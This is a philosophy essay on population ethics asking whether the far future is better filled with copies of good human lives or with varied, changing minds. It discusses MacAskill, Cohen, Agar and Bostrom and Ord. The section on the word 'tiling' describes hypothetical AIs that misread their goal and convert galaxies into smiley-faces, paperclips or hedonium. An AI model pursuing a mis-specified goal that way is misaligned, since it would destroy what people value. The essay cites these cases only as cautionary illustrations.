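# Filling the Future with Copies of Present-Day Humans, or with a Varied and Developing Civilisation

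## The two futures being compared

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose that, in the very long run, civilisation survives and has most of the reachable universe to live in. One of the field's less explored questions is whether it would be better to fill that space with people much like those alive now, or with many kinds of people and minds whose ways of living keep changing.

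In the Uniform future, exact or near copies of people like those alive today occupy all the available space. One of them might be a woman who teaches music in a mid-sized town, enjoys her work, raises two children and dies at ninety after a life she would gladly have lived again. Computers around star after star, in every galaxy that civilisation can reach, simulate her and her town, down to the same jokes in the same lessons. Nobody there is poor or suffers much.

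In the Developing future, the traveller would find something different at nearly every stop. Some inhabitants still have human bodies. Others have senses or emotions that no present language has a word for. They disagree about what is worth doing, and over ten thousand years they learn a good deal, drop some customs and change their minds about what matters.

A Human-shaped future is one in which human choices and values set the course, whatever beings live in it. It could take either form, since people might fill the galaxies with people like themselves or bring about minds quite unlike their own. The comparison also assumes that lives go well in both futures, because a Uniform future of miserable people would be bad for reasons unrelated to its uniformity.

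### Why the question arises

No society has yet faced a choice between uniformity and variety alone. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, observes in *The Saturation View* (2026) that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, they have tended to make people worse off too. Anyone who disliked uniformity therefore had other reasons to oppose it. Comparing two possible futures could separate the objection to uniformity itself from the objection to making people worse off.

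The essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* starts from the "astronomical amount" of unclaimed and unused resources in the universe, which could support far more lives than Earth can. Humanity may also have a lot of time, even if it never leaves Earth. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* draws on Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who used how long humans have already survived to estimate the background risk of human extinction. They put it at no more than 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the lower rate, humanity could expect roughly another 87,000 years on Earth, many times the span of written history, though that figure leaves out the dangers people create for themselves.

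The other prospect is a future of copied digital minds, which are minds that run on computers. Whether a digital mind could have experiences of its own is an open question. If it could, a civilisation would be able to search for the designs that get the most welfare out of given resources, and then run enormous numbers of exact copies. Two runs of one program on the same inputs need not differ at all, unlike identical twins, who become different people even when they grow up in the same house. MacAskill calls a future that consists almost entirely of such copies a monoculture, and he remarks that academic philosophers have hardly discussed it.

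Eric Schwitzgebel's *Duplicating the Universe* (2015) asks whether a universe that contains everything twice over is better than one that runs only once, and addresses the doubt that a question on this scale has an answer. A universe could be just like ours except that life on Earth never gets past microbes. Anyone who thinks ours is better or worse than that one already accepts that whole universes can differ in value, so there is plausibly also a fact about how the duplicated universe compares with the single one. This does not strictly follow, since someone could hold that only some pairs of universes are comparable, but they would need to explain why duplication belongs among the incomparable pairs. Schwitzgebel thinks there is at least a chance that the question will become practical, if people ever become "gods" who create universes, though copying digital minds would require much less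 than that.

### Terms for comparing populations

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else, but much of the comparison doesn't depend on the answer.

A population axiology is a theory that ranks possible populations from better to worse. The simplest is the total view, on which a population is better if its sum of welfare is greater. Ten people with welfare 8 each have a total of 80, and a hundred people with welfare 1 each have a total of 100. The hundred are therefore the better population on the total view, while the ten are better on the average view, which ranks populations by welfare per person. The total view implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some vastly larger population of lives barely worth living is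 better.

On the total view, only the sum of welfare matters. A thousand copies of one life at welfare level 80 come to 80,000, while a thousand different lives that average 79 come to 79,000, so the copies are better on this view. MacAskill draws a similar contrast between two imagined worlds, Variety and Homogeneity.

Three principles support that verdict, and the total view satisfies all of them. Pareto is the principle that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. Anonymity is the principle that only the pattern of welfare levels matters, not who has them or what their lives are like. Replacing a poet at level 80 with a fisherman at level 80 leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. Separability is the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. If it holds, whether it is better to create a particular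 life doesn't depend on whether the universe is empty or already contains a trillion lives just like it. Anyone who thinks the trillionth copy is worth less than the first must reject both Separability and Anonymity.

The remaining term is final value, the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, use "intrinsic value" in much the same sense. They contrast it with the value of a diverse set of tools, which is useful because complex jobs need different tools. A varied civilisation might likewise learn faster, or survive a shock that would destroy a uniform one. A defender of the total view can welcome those benefits, since they raise welfare in the long run. The dispute is over whether variety adds any further value when both futures have those benefits equally.

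Diversity is a slightly odd candidate for final value, because no individual has it. Baum and Owe note that it makes little sense to ask how diverse a frog is (unless one means the microorganisms in its gut), but one can ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. By the same reasoning, the music teacher loses nothing by having copies. If the Uniform future has a defect, it belongs to the population as a whole, and no one in it need be worse off.

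### Variety and development

The two futures differ in variety, which is how different people are from one another at a given time, and in development, which is how much life changes over time. A future can have both, only one, or neither, so there are four cases.

| | Little changes over time | Culture, knowledge and values go on changing |
|---|---|---|
| **People much alike at any one time** | The music teacher's town, repeated around every star for as long as the stars last | A civilisation of copies who all take up each new art or discovery together |
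| **People of many kinds at any one time** | Ten thousand peoples with different bodies, languages and faiths, each repeating its ancestors' customs | Many kinds of minds, all of them still learning and revising their aims |

A varied world might never change because its founders loved diversity so much that they forbade anyone to alter it. This would be a case of lock-in, in which an arrangement of society or values becomes practically impossible to change. Such a world could be as varied as the Developing future at any given date, but nobody in it would discover anything new, and any moral mistake its founders had made would last.

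The uniform world that changes is harder to picture, but a thought experiment of MacAskill's helps. Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time, and had to choose between reliving the single best experience over and over and having a wide range of wonderful ones. He expects most people to choose the range, even if the repeated experience would never become boring. Now suppose a computer runs that long and varied life, and a trillion other computers run it in step. The inhabitants are exact copies of each other at every moment, yet each of them studies, tires of old pleasures, discovers new ones and changes her mind, for perhaps a million years. MacAskill uses the thought experiment to argue for variety between lives, but that takes a further step, because wanting variety within one's own life is compatible with having a trillion duplicates.

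Variety and development are not wholly independent. A civilisation that is uniform at any one time but keeps changing will contain many kinds of life over its whole history. One way to isolate development is to imagine, as far as one can, a history with all the same lives as the Developing future but in jumbled order, so that no generation builds on the one before. If the jumbled history seems worse, something besides variety must account for the difference.

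### Three grades of uniformity

A future can be uniform to a greater or lesser degree, and how strong the objections are depends a great deal on the degree.

In the most extreme case, one life recurs with every experience the same each time. Unless that life is solitary, the person's friends must recur too, so the repeated unit would probably be a town or a planet. If a planet of eight billion different people were repeated a trillion times, the copies would be identical, but each would contain a great deal of variety.

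A less extreme version consists of near copies, who have the same kind of mind and much the same course of life but separate histories. *Birthday Parties and Actuaries*, a short story from a creative writing contest, suggests how this might feel. The narrator, L, splits into copies every year. Three infant Ls play together on the first birthday, nine toddlers on the second, and on the fourth 81 four-year-olds run wild in a hotel ballroom. By thirteen, L groups the others by how long ago they diverged, with three from one year ago, nine from two years ago, and so on. All of them began as one child, but each has had experiences that the others have not.

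In the mildest version, people live in every galaxy within reach and are as varied as people are today. No one is a copy of anyone else, but all their thoughts and feelings are of kinds that present-day humans could have.

These versions differ in their diversity. Baum and Owe use Stirling's (2007) definition, under which diversity depends on the number of categories in a group, how evenly the members are spread among them, and how different the categories are from each other, which Stirling calls disparity. A rodent and a frog make a more diverse pair than a rodent and a marsupial, because the rodent and the marsupial are both mammals. A future of exact copies of a single life has one category. A future of near copies can be sorted into any number of categories, but they would hardly differ. A population that stays within the present human range has many categories and could be spread evenly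 among them, but its disparity is limited, since the shopkeeper and the monk are presumably closer to each other than either would be to a mind with a wholly different origin.

An argument against exact copies may therefore not apply to a population that stays within the present human range. Suppose someone holds that two runs of the same experience are a single experience, so further copies add nothing. This objection no longer applies if the runs differ in a few details. In *The Saturation View: some responses*, MacAskill points out that a person who reasons this way should be satisfied with a huge number of almost identical lives that differ only trivially. An objection to monotony also applies to near copies, but it is weak against a population in which no one closely resembles anyone else.

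Anyone who objects to that last population on grounds of variety has to claim that lives outside the human range would add something that no number of different human lives could supply. MacAskill makes this claim on the condition that his theory of the value of variety is roughly right. In that case, he says, a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human in origin and inspiration, with no AI or alien-like forms among them. This is far more contestable than the complaint about exact copies, because it depends on what share of the possible kinds of good life are human, and nobody currently knows how to measure that.

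The three versions are also likely to appeal to different people. Someone who wants human beings to stay as they are has reason to favour the present human range, but no particular reason to want anyone copied. Someone who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare may favour exact copies of whatever mind produces the most welfare for the resources it uses, and there is little reason to expect that mind to be human.

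### Where the word "tiling" comes from

Tiling means filling all available space and matter with repetitions of one pattern. The word has a bad name largely because of arguments about how artificial intelligence could go wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and would have human happiness as their innate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected that such a machine would end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces". Hibbard replied indignantly that any superintelligence could tell a molecular picture from a real smile. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty is which concept of "smile" the machine would adopt, not whether it could tell the two apart. The training examples would fit a concept that includes the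 molecular faces just as well as one that excludes them, and nothing in them would make the machine adopt the concept its makers had in mind.

A better-known image uses paperclips instead of faces. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a discussion site where Yudkowsky has published much of his work, describes a hypothetical AI that devotes first Earth and then more and more of space to making paperclips. According to the entry, it would be stupid for humans to do this, because they would sacrifice things they value, such as "life, love, and variety". According to another LessWrong entry, *Complexity of value*, the likely result of an AI without human values may be "just a dull, boring loss", without malice.

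People later used the word for hedonium, a tile that might have value. Hedonium is matter arranged in whatever way best generates pleasure. A passage reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's page *Hedonium* describes a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is pleasure. It might convert matter into computers and run digital minds in states of euphoria. For efficiency, it would leave out any mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory. According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people consider this a good outcome, while others treat its awfulness as evidence that happiness is not the only thing of value. MacAskill comments that people normally use the phrase "tiling the universe with hedonium" pejoratively, and "for a reason".

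The reproach mixes two complaints, that the thing being copied has little or no value and that it is repeated. One paperclip in an otherwise empty universe would be as worthless as a galaxy of them. The value of a single unit of hedonium is disputed, because many people doubt that a mind without memory or understanding can have a good life, however much pleasure it feels. The music teacher's life is good by assumption, so anything wrong with building her town around every star must come from the repetition.

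## The case that copies of a good life are as good as different lives

Welfarists hold that the value of an outcome depends only on how well lives go for those who live them. A music teacher with an exact copy in another galaxy loves her children just as much as she would without one, and she gains just as much if a surgeon saves her sight. Since the copy makes no difference to her, welfarists see no reason why her life should add less to the world because of it.

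In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one reader of MacAskill's proposal says he has an identical twin whose life has been eerily similar to his own, and asks whether he now has less moral worth than other people. Repeated suffering is harder to discount. As a reader of Forethought's forum summary points out, torture is no less bad for its victim because someone else has already suffered the same torture. Anyone who gives less weight to repeated joy but full weight to repeated pain has to explain the difference.

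These examples don't by themselves show that copies of a good life add as much value as different lives. A defender of variety already accepts that the music teacher loses nothing by having copies, and disputes only how much her life adds to the value of the whole. To reach their conclusion, welfarists also need the premise that an outcome's value consists only in how good it is for the people in it. Two widely accepted principles, Pareto and Anonymity, together imply much of that premise.

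### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill's Forethought draft describes two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, with an enormous range of bodies, personalities, talents and achievements. Near-duplicates are so rare that having one would make a person unusual, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill finds Variety intuitively better, but Pareto and Anonymity together entail that Homogeneity is better.

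To illustrate the proof with three people, suppose Variety contains a sailor with welfare 80, a botanist with 85 and a cellist with 90.

1. Raise the sailor and the botanist to 90, without changing the kinds of lives they lead. MacAskill calls the resulting world Variety\*. Two people are better off and no one is worse off, so by Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety.
2. Compare Variety\* with Homogeneity, which contains three identical cellists at 90. Each world has three people at 90, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
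3. Homogeneity is exactly as good as Variety\*, which is better than Variety. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The same steps work for any number of people, but they assume that Variety\* is possible. It would not be possible if no sailor could reach 90 without giving up the sailor's life. The assumption is fairly mild here because the gaps in welfare are small.

The best place to challenge this argument is its second step. The first step improves people's lives without changing what kind of lives they are, and MacAskill accepts a version of Pareto restricted to such changes. The second step uses Anonymity, which he accepts only between worlds that match in both their welfare levels and their kinds of life. Variety\* and Homogeneity don't match in their kinds of life.

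Part of Anonymity's appeal comes from impartiality, the idea that nobody's welfare counts for more because of who they are. But impartiality requires only that the world stay equally good if the sailor and the cellist trade places, so that each lives the other's life. Replacing the sailor with a second cellist, by contrast, removes a kind of life from the world. Calling that change neutral assumes that what a life is like doesn't matter once its welfare level is fixed, which defenders of variety deny. So the proof shows that they must give up Anonymity, but it gives them little independent reason to keep it.

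One reader of the newsletter doubts that the people in Homogeneity could be as well off as the original cellist, who had a husband, a teacher and a rival. None of them exist in a world that contains only copies of her. If her copies believe they have these relationships, they are deceived about nearly everything they care about, which makes their lives much worse on many theories of welfare. If they know the truth, they live in a dull world where they never meet anyone different from themselves.

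The natural fix is to copy her whole town. The total view would then favour copying whichever town produces the most welfare for the resources it uses. The proof from Pareto and Anonymity becomes less simple, because welfare will vary within the best town, and giving another town the same distribution of welfare might make someone there worse off.

### Why the standard theories agree

Four familiar kinds of population axiology rank Homogeneity above Variety, as MacAskill notes in Forethought's short version of the argument. Suppose each world has 1,000 people. In Variety, half have welfare 80 and half have 90, while in Homogeneity everyone has 90. A critical-level view counts only how far each person's welfare exceeds some fixed level, which is 20 in the table. Egalitarian views give weight to equality, measured here by the gap between the best off and the worst off.

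| View | Variety | Homogeneity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total welfare | 85,000 | 90,000 |
| Average welfare | 85 | 90 |
| Total welfare above the critical level | 65,000 | 70,000 |
| Gap between best and worst off (smaller is better) | 10 | 0 |

The choice of critical level makes no difference, because both worlds have the same number of people and the view subtracts the same amount from each. A compromise between the total and average views would also favour Homogeneity, because it ranks higher on both. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, describes such compromises, called variable value theories, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones.

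The agreement of these four theories does not amount to four separate pieces of evidence against variety, because all four compare worlds using only welfare levels. MacAskill calls this restriction formal welfarism. A theory that satisfies it can never count the differences between a thousand people's lives in Variety's favour. He adds that such a theory must either prefer Homogeneity or treat the two worlds as incomparable.

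### Spending a fixed stock of resources

Variety and Homogeneity have equal populations, but a civilisation deciding how to use the galaxies would have a fixed stock of resources, and some lives would cost more than others. Suppose it has 1,000 units to spend. Life A yields 10 points of welfare per unit, life B yields 9, and a present-day human life yields 4. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

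| Use of the 1,000 units | Total welfare |
|---|---:|
| All on life A | 10,000 |
| Half on A and half on B | 9,500 |
| All on present-day human lives | 4,000 |

If the civilisation spends *a* units on A, *b* on B and *h* on human lives, the total is 10*a* + 9*b* + 4*h*. Moving a unit from A to B lowers the total by 1, and moving one from A to human lives lowers it by 6. Because the sum is linear, these losses are the same however many units have already been moved, so the total is highest when every unit goes to A. This would be true even if B yielded 9.999 per unit, so on the total view the civilisation should make only the most efficient life, however narrow its lead.

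This would change if two ways of life tied. One newsletter reader asks why several ways of life couldn't produce equally high welfare per unit. If B also yielded 10, every mixture of A and B would total 10,000, so a uniform population and a mixed one would be equally good on the total view. Exact ties may be unlikely, but near-ties could be common, in which case a civilisation could have considerable variety with little loss of welfare, though on the total view it would still be slightly worse than a uniform population living the best life.

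The standard theories also differ on which life to copy, even when they all favour uniformity. Suppose life A has welfare 40 and uses 4 units of resources, while a grander life has welfare 100 and uses 20. With 1,000 units, the civilisation could create 250 copies of A, with total welfare of 10,000, or 50 copies of the grander life, with a total of 5,000. On the total view, the copies of A are better. On the average view, the copies of the grander life are better. They are also better on a critical-level view with its level at 30, by 3,500 to 2,500. Egalitarians would find perfect equality in either population.

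Copying might save resources. A commenter on the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* guesses that running another instance of an existing digital person might take a ten-thousandth of the resources needed to create a new one, because the hardware would already hold that person's data. Any such saving would let the same resources support more copies than new people, so a varied population would have to add more value per life to be as good.

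Savings of this kind don't depend on digital minds. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) imagines a society that sends frozen human embryos to other stars, where robots raise the first generation. Each vessel will hold about a million people indefinitely. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into many sets of identical twins, so every colony begins with the same people. Under the Unique Plan, each colony has different founders. Identical colonies are much easier to produce, so the Identical Plan settles more stars, and sooner.

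Livermore then sets aside the practical objections by assuming that the Identical Plan does better even after allowing for the danger that one unforeseen problem could ruin many similar colonies, and that the colonists don't mind having near copies elsewhere. If the choice is between 1,200 identical colonies and 1,000 unique ones, each with the same welfare, the total view favours the 1,200. Livermore uses the term "homic", from the Greek for "same", for views that give no weight to the variety of experiences. He rejects these views and thinks the Unique Plan has a merit that the total leaves out. Even so, his example is probably the most direct welfarist argument for near copies of human beings, because in it human lives are the only ones available and copying makes more of them possible.

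### Who would benefit from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley does not share MacAskill's starting intuition. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he says Homogeneity is obviously the better world, because switching to Variety would lower some particular person's welfare and raise no one else's. He argues that nobody in the more varied universe would benefit from the variety, and that you wouldn't care about it if you had to live there. He cites Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, which contrasts how interesting a utopia is to look at with how good it is to live in.

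The essay *The Reified Referent* sides with Thornley, using an example in which nobody loses any welfare. Two people in sealed rooms never learn of each other's existence. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither world is better for either person. The essay argues that calling the first world better makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who looks into both rooms and likes to see a difference.

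One of MacAskill's two replies to Thornley is that he never claimed the people in Variety were better off, since his claim concerns the pattern of value in the world. If Pareto rules out such claims, it also rules out any value that art, knowledge or the natural environment might have apart from their effects on welfare. This is a fair point, but it will only persuade people who already believe in such values. *The Reified Referent* accepts the consequence even for truth, which it treats as enormously valuable, but only for its effects on experience.

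Valuing variety doesn't require a belief in value outside experience, either. G. E. Moore imagined two uninhabited worlds, one exceedingly beautiful and the other as ugly as anyone can imagine, and thought there was reason to prefer the beautiful one. Livermore sees no moral difference between them because nobody experiences either, but he thinks the variety of experiences matters where they do occur. He compares this to caring about equality, which is also a fact about a whole population that no individual has to notice.

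The complaint that variety is better for no one is also a problem for the total view, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare. *The Reified Referent* admits that this is puzzling, and answers that adding up welfare only counts what people actually feel, whereas nobody in the sealed rooms feels the differences between the rooms. A commenter objects that adding is itself a choice of method, since one could average instead. I think the objection succeeds, because how good each life is for the person living it doesn't settle whether 250 lives at a welfare level of 40 are better than 50 lives at 100.

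Thornley's objection also assumes that someone who is very well off in Homogeneity would exist in Variety too, with a worse life. But the sailor and the cellist's copy are presumably different people if they have different parents and different genes. Choosing Variety would then mean that the sailor exists instead of the copy, and neither is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Livermore sets aside the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, because some versions of it would make his two plans impossible to compare. If the two worlds contain different people, Pareto alone can't rank them, and the case for Homogeneity depends on Anonymity again.

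In his other reply, MacAskill returns to the choice between a varied life and one best moment repeated forever. If you choose the varied life, most of your moments will be slightly worse than the best one, and your self at one of those moments might complain. MacAskill thinks the complaint would miss the point, because your life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, the same reasoning could apply to a whole population. He suggests that, morally speaking, we are perhaps all living one life, though he doesn't want to rely too heavily on this idea.

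However, the reply needs something like that thought. When you choose a varied life, your life as a whole is richer for you. No one lives through all the lives in Variety, so there is no one for whom the whole population is richer in the same way.

Welfarists also have an explanation of why Variety seems better to so many people. Several commenters on Forethought's forum summary suspect that people imagine living in Homogeneity and being bored there. The welfare levels already include any boredom, so anyone who rates the world lower because of it is counting it twice. This mistake probably accounts for some of the intuition, but how much is unclear, since MacAskill reports that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for the practical benefits of variety.

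### Eleven identical people or ten different ones

*Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different, and finds the second group more valuable. A commenter responds by imagining a choice between saving eleven identical people and saving ten different ones. The commenter says the eleven would argue that you should save them because there is one more of them, and each one's life matters as much to them as the life of any of the ten matters to that person.

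The same commenter considers whether the eleven are like one person who lives the same stretch of life eleven times, forgetting everything each time. Arguably they are not, because that person would object to the amnesia and the repetition, whereas the eleven probably wouldn't mind having copies. This gives some reason to doubt MacAskill's comparison between a population and a single life.

Participants in the discussion of *Population ethics and the value of variety* disagree about what the eleven would want. One finds it plausible that identical people would value themselves less, so a hundred of them might prefer to save one different person over one of their own. Another thinks eleven copies who never diverge are more like one person with especially intense experiences, which raises the separate question of whether exact copies add any experience at all.

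The rescue case is persuasive about people who already exist. Each of the eleven has a life to lose, and it would be hard to tell one of them that she must die because ten others are like her. But when a civilisation decides what kinds of people to create, those people do not exist yet. If it creates ten different people instead of eleven identical ones, there is no eleventh person to whom it owes an explanation. Someone could therefore save the eleven, on the grounds that existing people have equal claims to be saved, and still think it better to create the ten. The total view treats the two choices alike, but the rescue case does not show that this is right.

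### What this means for present-day humans

The welfarist argument answers one objection to the Uniform future, that there is something wrong with copying good lives, but it does not show that the lives worth copying are human. In the allocation example, spending everything on present-day humans yields 4,000, less than half the yield of either A or B. MacAskill's Homogeneity is selective too. It repeats the best-off person in Variety, so it would repeat the music teacher only if nobody else had a better life.

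With the same figures, the Developing future could easily be better than a Uniform future of humans on the total view. Suppose the civilisation divides its 1,000 units equally among five kinds of mind that yield 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 points per unit, for a total of 6,000. A welfarist would regard this as wasteful compared with 10,000 from life A, but 50% better than the all-human future. The calculation gives no value to variety itself. The mixed population does better than the human one because most of its members get more welfare from the same resources.

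Human lives would be the best choice if they were the only good lives anyone could create, as in Livermore's colonies, or if the alternatives had no experiences. Suppose life A is a digital mind that has the welfare its designers expect with probability *p*, and none otherwise. Its expected yield is 10*p* per unit, which is less than the 4 for a human life whenever *p* is below 40 per cent. A welfarist with serious doubts about digital minds could therefore have good reason to fill the galaxies with biological humans.

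A simulated music teacher might need far fewer resources than a living one. That would raise the human figure, perhaps a great deal, but the same savings would presumably be available to other digital minds. Human minds evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the most efficient at producing welfare. Even if the choice were restricted to human beings, on the total view copies of the music teacher would be no better or worse than a mixture of different people who did equally well on the same resources. A welfarist who wants the music teacher's town around every star, and would refuse to replace it with life A, needs some reason to care about human beings in particular, which neither Pareto nor Anonymity can provide.

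## The case for keeping people as they are

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there was reason to keep human beings much as they are, even if better creatures could replace them. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a general bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. (Cohen was a socialist, so this is not conservatism in the party-political sense.) Suppose a museum could destroy a fine statue and use the marble to make a slightly finer one. Cohen thought anyone who happily agreed would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when they ought to care about the statue itself.

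### Particular and personal valuing

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. In particular valuing, a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is. Anyone can value Michelangelo's *David* in this way, even without a connection to it. In personal valuing, a person values something because of its special relation to them. A woman may value her wedding dress in this way because she married in it. The dress may be quite ordinary, but a more beautiful one would not have that history with her.

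Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could destroy *David* and use its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. They then suppose that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and wants to destroy it to make something better still. The case for stopping him seems much weaker, presumably because nobody has had time to form a history with *Eve*. They conclude that personal value typically gives stronger reasons than particular value, and that shared history is a large part of why.

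Cohen applies both ideas to human beings. He would be reluctant to use genetic engineering to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. In his view, human beings have a certain kind of value, and in addition "they are us". Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out that this avoids a problem for many opponents of human enhancement, who have to explain why blind evolution should have produced a nature of special worth. Cohen can say that if evolution had made us very different, we would have had the same reason to keep that nature.

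He accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing something, though we should still regret what we lose. He also says that justice always takes priority over the bias.

However, existing and having value may not be enough to make a thing worth preserving. A pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to keep it when a more pleasant one is available. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and would benefit from being preserved. This applies to the music teacher, who is better off if she goes on living, but not to the sensation.

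### Human capacities and human successors

Cohen's reasons would apply to any valuable creature that happened to exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues more specifically that much of what humans value depends on human capacities. He argues against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond anything humans have had. He holds that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. The music teacher, for example, is delighted when a nervous pupil gets through a difficult piece, partly because she remembers finding it difficult herself. A mind that could master any instrument in a second might find nothing to enjoy in the pupil's success.

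In *Humanity's End*, Agar also warns that greatly extending our lives could eliminate very valuable experiences, and that the most dramatic ways of enhancing our minds might kill us. According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, he separates whether someone remains the same individual from what makes their continued existence valuable, so survival alone might not be enough. A radically enhanced music teacher could be the same individual but no longer care about her pupils.

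Agar's argument is stronger as advice to existing people than as a guide to whom we should create. The music teacher would lose something if she stopped caring about music, but a new kind of mind created in an empty galaxy would have no earlier attachments to lose. If value is relative to species, that mind's life could also be excellent by its own standards, even without human pleasures. The argument still gives humans, who are making the choice, a reason to want a future that contains some of what they value.

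Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care who comes after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many of their projects would then seem pointless to them. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little reason to keep working on a cure she expected to take decades if nobody would be alive to use it. Scheffler also considers a world where everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early there, but he still expects people to lose interest in much of what they do. He concludes that the value we find in our own lives depends, more than we usually notice, on other people living after us.

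Whether this argument favours human successors depends on what they are like. Minds with no interest in health, music or knowledge would not carry on anything we had started. But the argument doesn't obviously require successors to have human bodies, or even human emotions, as long as they can understand our projects and care about continuing them.

### What we know about human minds

Another argument is that we can be more certain about human minds than about new kinds of mind. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one human being is conscious. Other humans have similar brains, behave in similar ways and share our evolutionary origins, so we can infer that they are conscious too about as safely as we can infer anything about another mind. People have also spent thousands of years telling one another what makes their lives go well or badly. The makers of an untried digital mind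 might not know whether it felt anything or, if it did, whether its experiences were good. It might report happiness only because they had built it to.

The second doubt raises the chance of success at which a digital life becomes the better choice. In the earlier allocation example, a digital life that might yield 10 points did better in expectation than a human life, at 4, whenever its chance of success was above 40 per cent. That calculation assumed that a failed digital mind would feel nothing, but it might suffer. Suppose half of the possible failures yield 0 and the other half yield −10. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected yield is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5, which exceeds 4 only when *p* is above 60 per cent.

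Copying one new design of being across every galaxy raises the stakes, because if those beings turned out to suffer, they would suffer everywhere. Someone especially averse to catastrophe could therefore prefer human lives even if the new design's chance of success were well above 60 per cent.

### The reversal test

All these arguments favour something familiar, and they may seem persuasive because it is familiar. Psychologists have found that people often prefer what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which one group of students received decorated mugs and another chocolate bars. About 90 per cent declined to swap, although the experimenters had assigned the gifts at random.

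Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have become attached to their gifts. Such attachment need not be irrational, and it somewhat resembles Cohen's personal valuing. Attachment is less likely to explain their example from California, where researchers asked two groups of electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their existing arrangement and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's more reliable service.

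The reversal test is a way to detect this bias in judgements about consequences. Bostrom and Ord apply it to raising human intelligence, but it works the same way for lifespan or emotional range.

1. Take a change that someone expects to make things worse overall, such as giving people a wider range of emotions.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction, so that people have a narrower range than they do now.
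3. If they think this would also make things worse, they are treating the present range as a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way is a loss.
4. Only a few points on a scale are likely to be local optima, so they owe an explanation of why the present happens to be one of them.
5. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present range because it is the present one.

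Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations that a defender of the status quo could give. One is that evolution may have found the optimum, which is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution selects for leaving descendants, not for living well, and it shaped humans in conditions very different from ours.

Another explanation is the cost of changing, as when a country keeps an inferior system of measurement because switching is expensive. This explanation is weaker for settlers in an empty galaxy, who would have few institutions to convert. Someone might also hold that we have reason to benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On that view, we have no general moral reason to create either better kinds of people or copies of the music teacher.

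Risk is the explanation closest to the argument from certainty. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by probability. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed some dangers but could not have foreseen poetry or medicine. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the dangers. It doesn't settle the calculation for digital minds, because we may have specific reasons to doubt that they would feel anything, and a mind that feels nothing would gain little from unforeseen benefits.

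Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Almost everyone would want to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would want to add fresh poison to keep intelligence where it was. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher level is good when it comes about in this way, then using the therapy without any poisoning would presumably have been good too. People's answers already take account of risk and the drawbacks of change, so a defender of the status quo can't easily appeal to those again.

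The test challenges people who claim that a change in either direction would have worse consequences. It does not refute Cohen, who admits that the replacement might be more valuable and still wants to keep what exists. The poisoning story is harder for him to answer, because his view might seem to give people some reason to preserve the intelligence they are used to. He could reply that they would remain the same valuable creatures after becoming cleverer.

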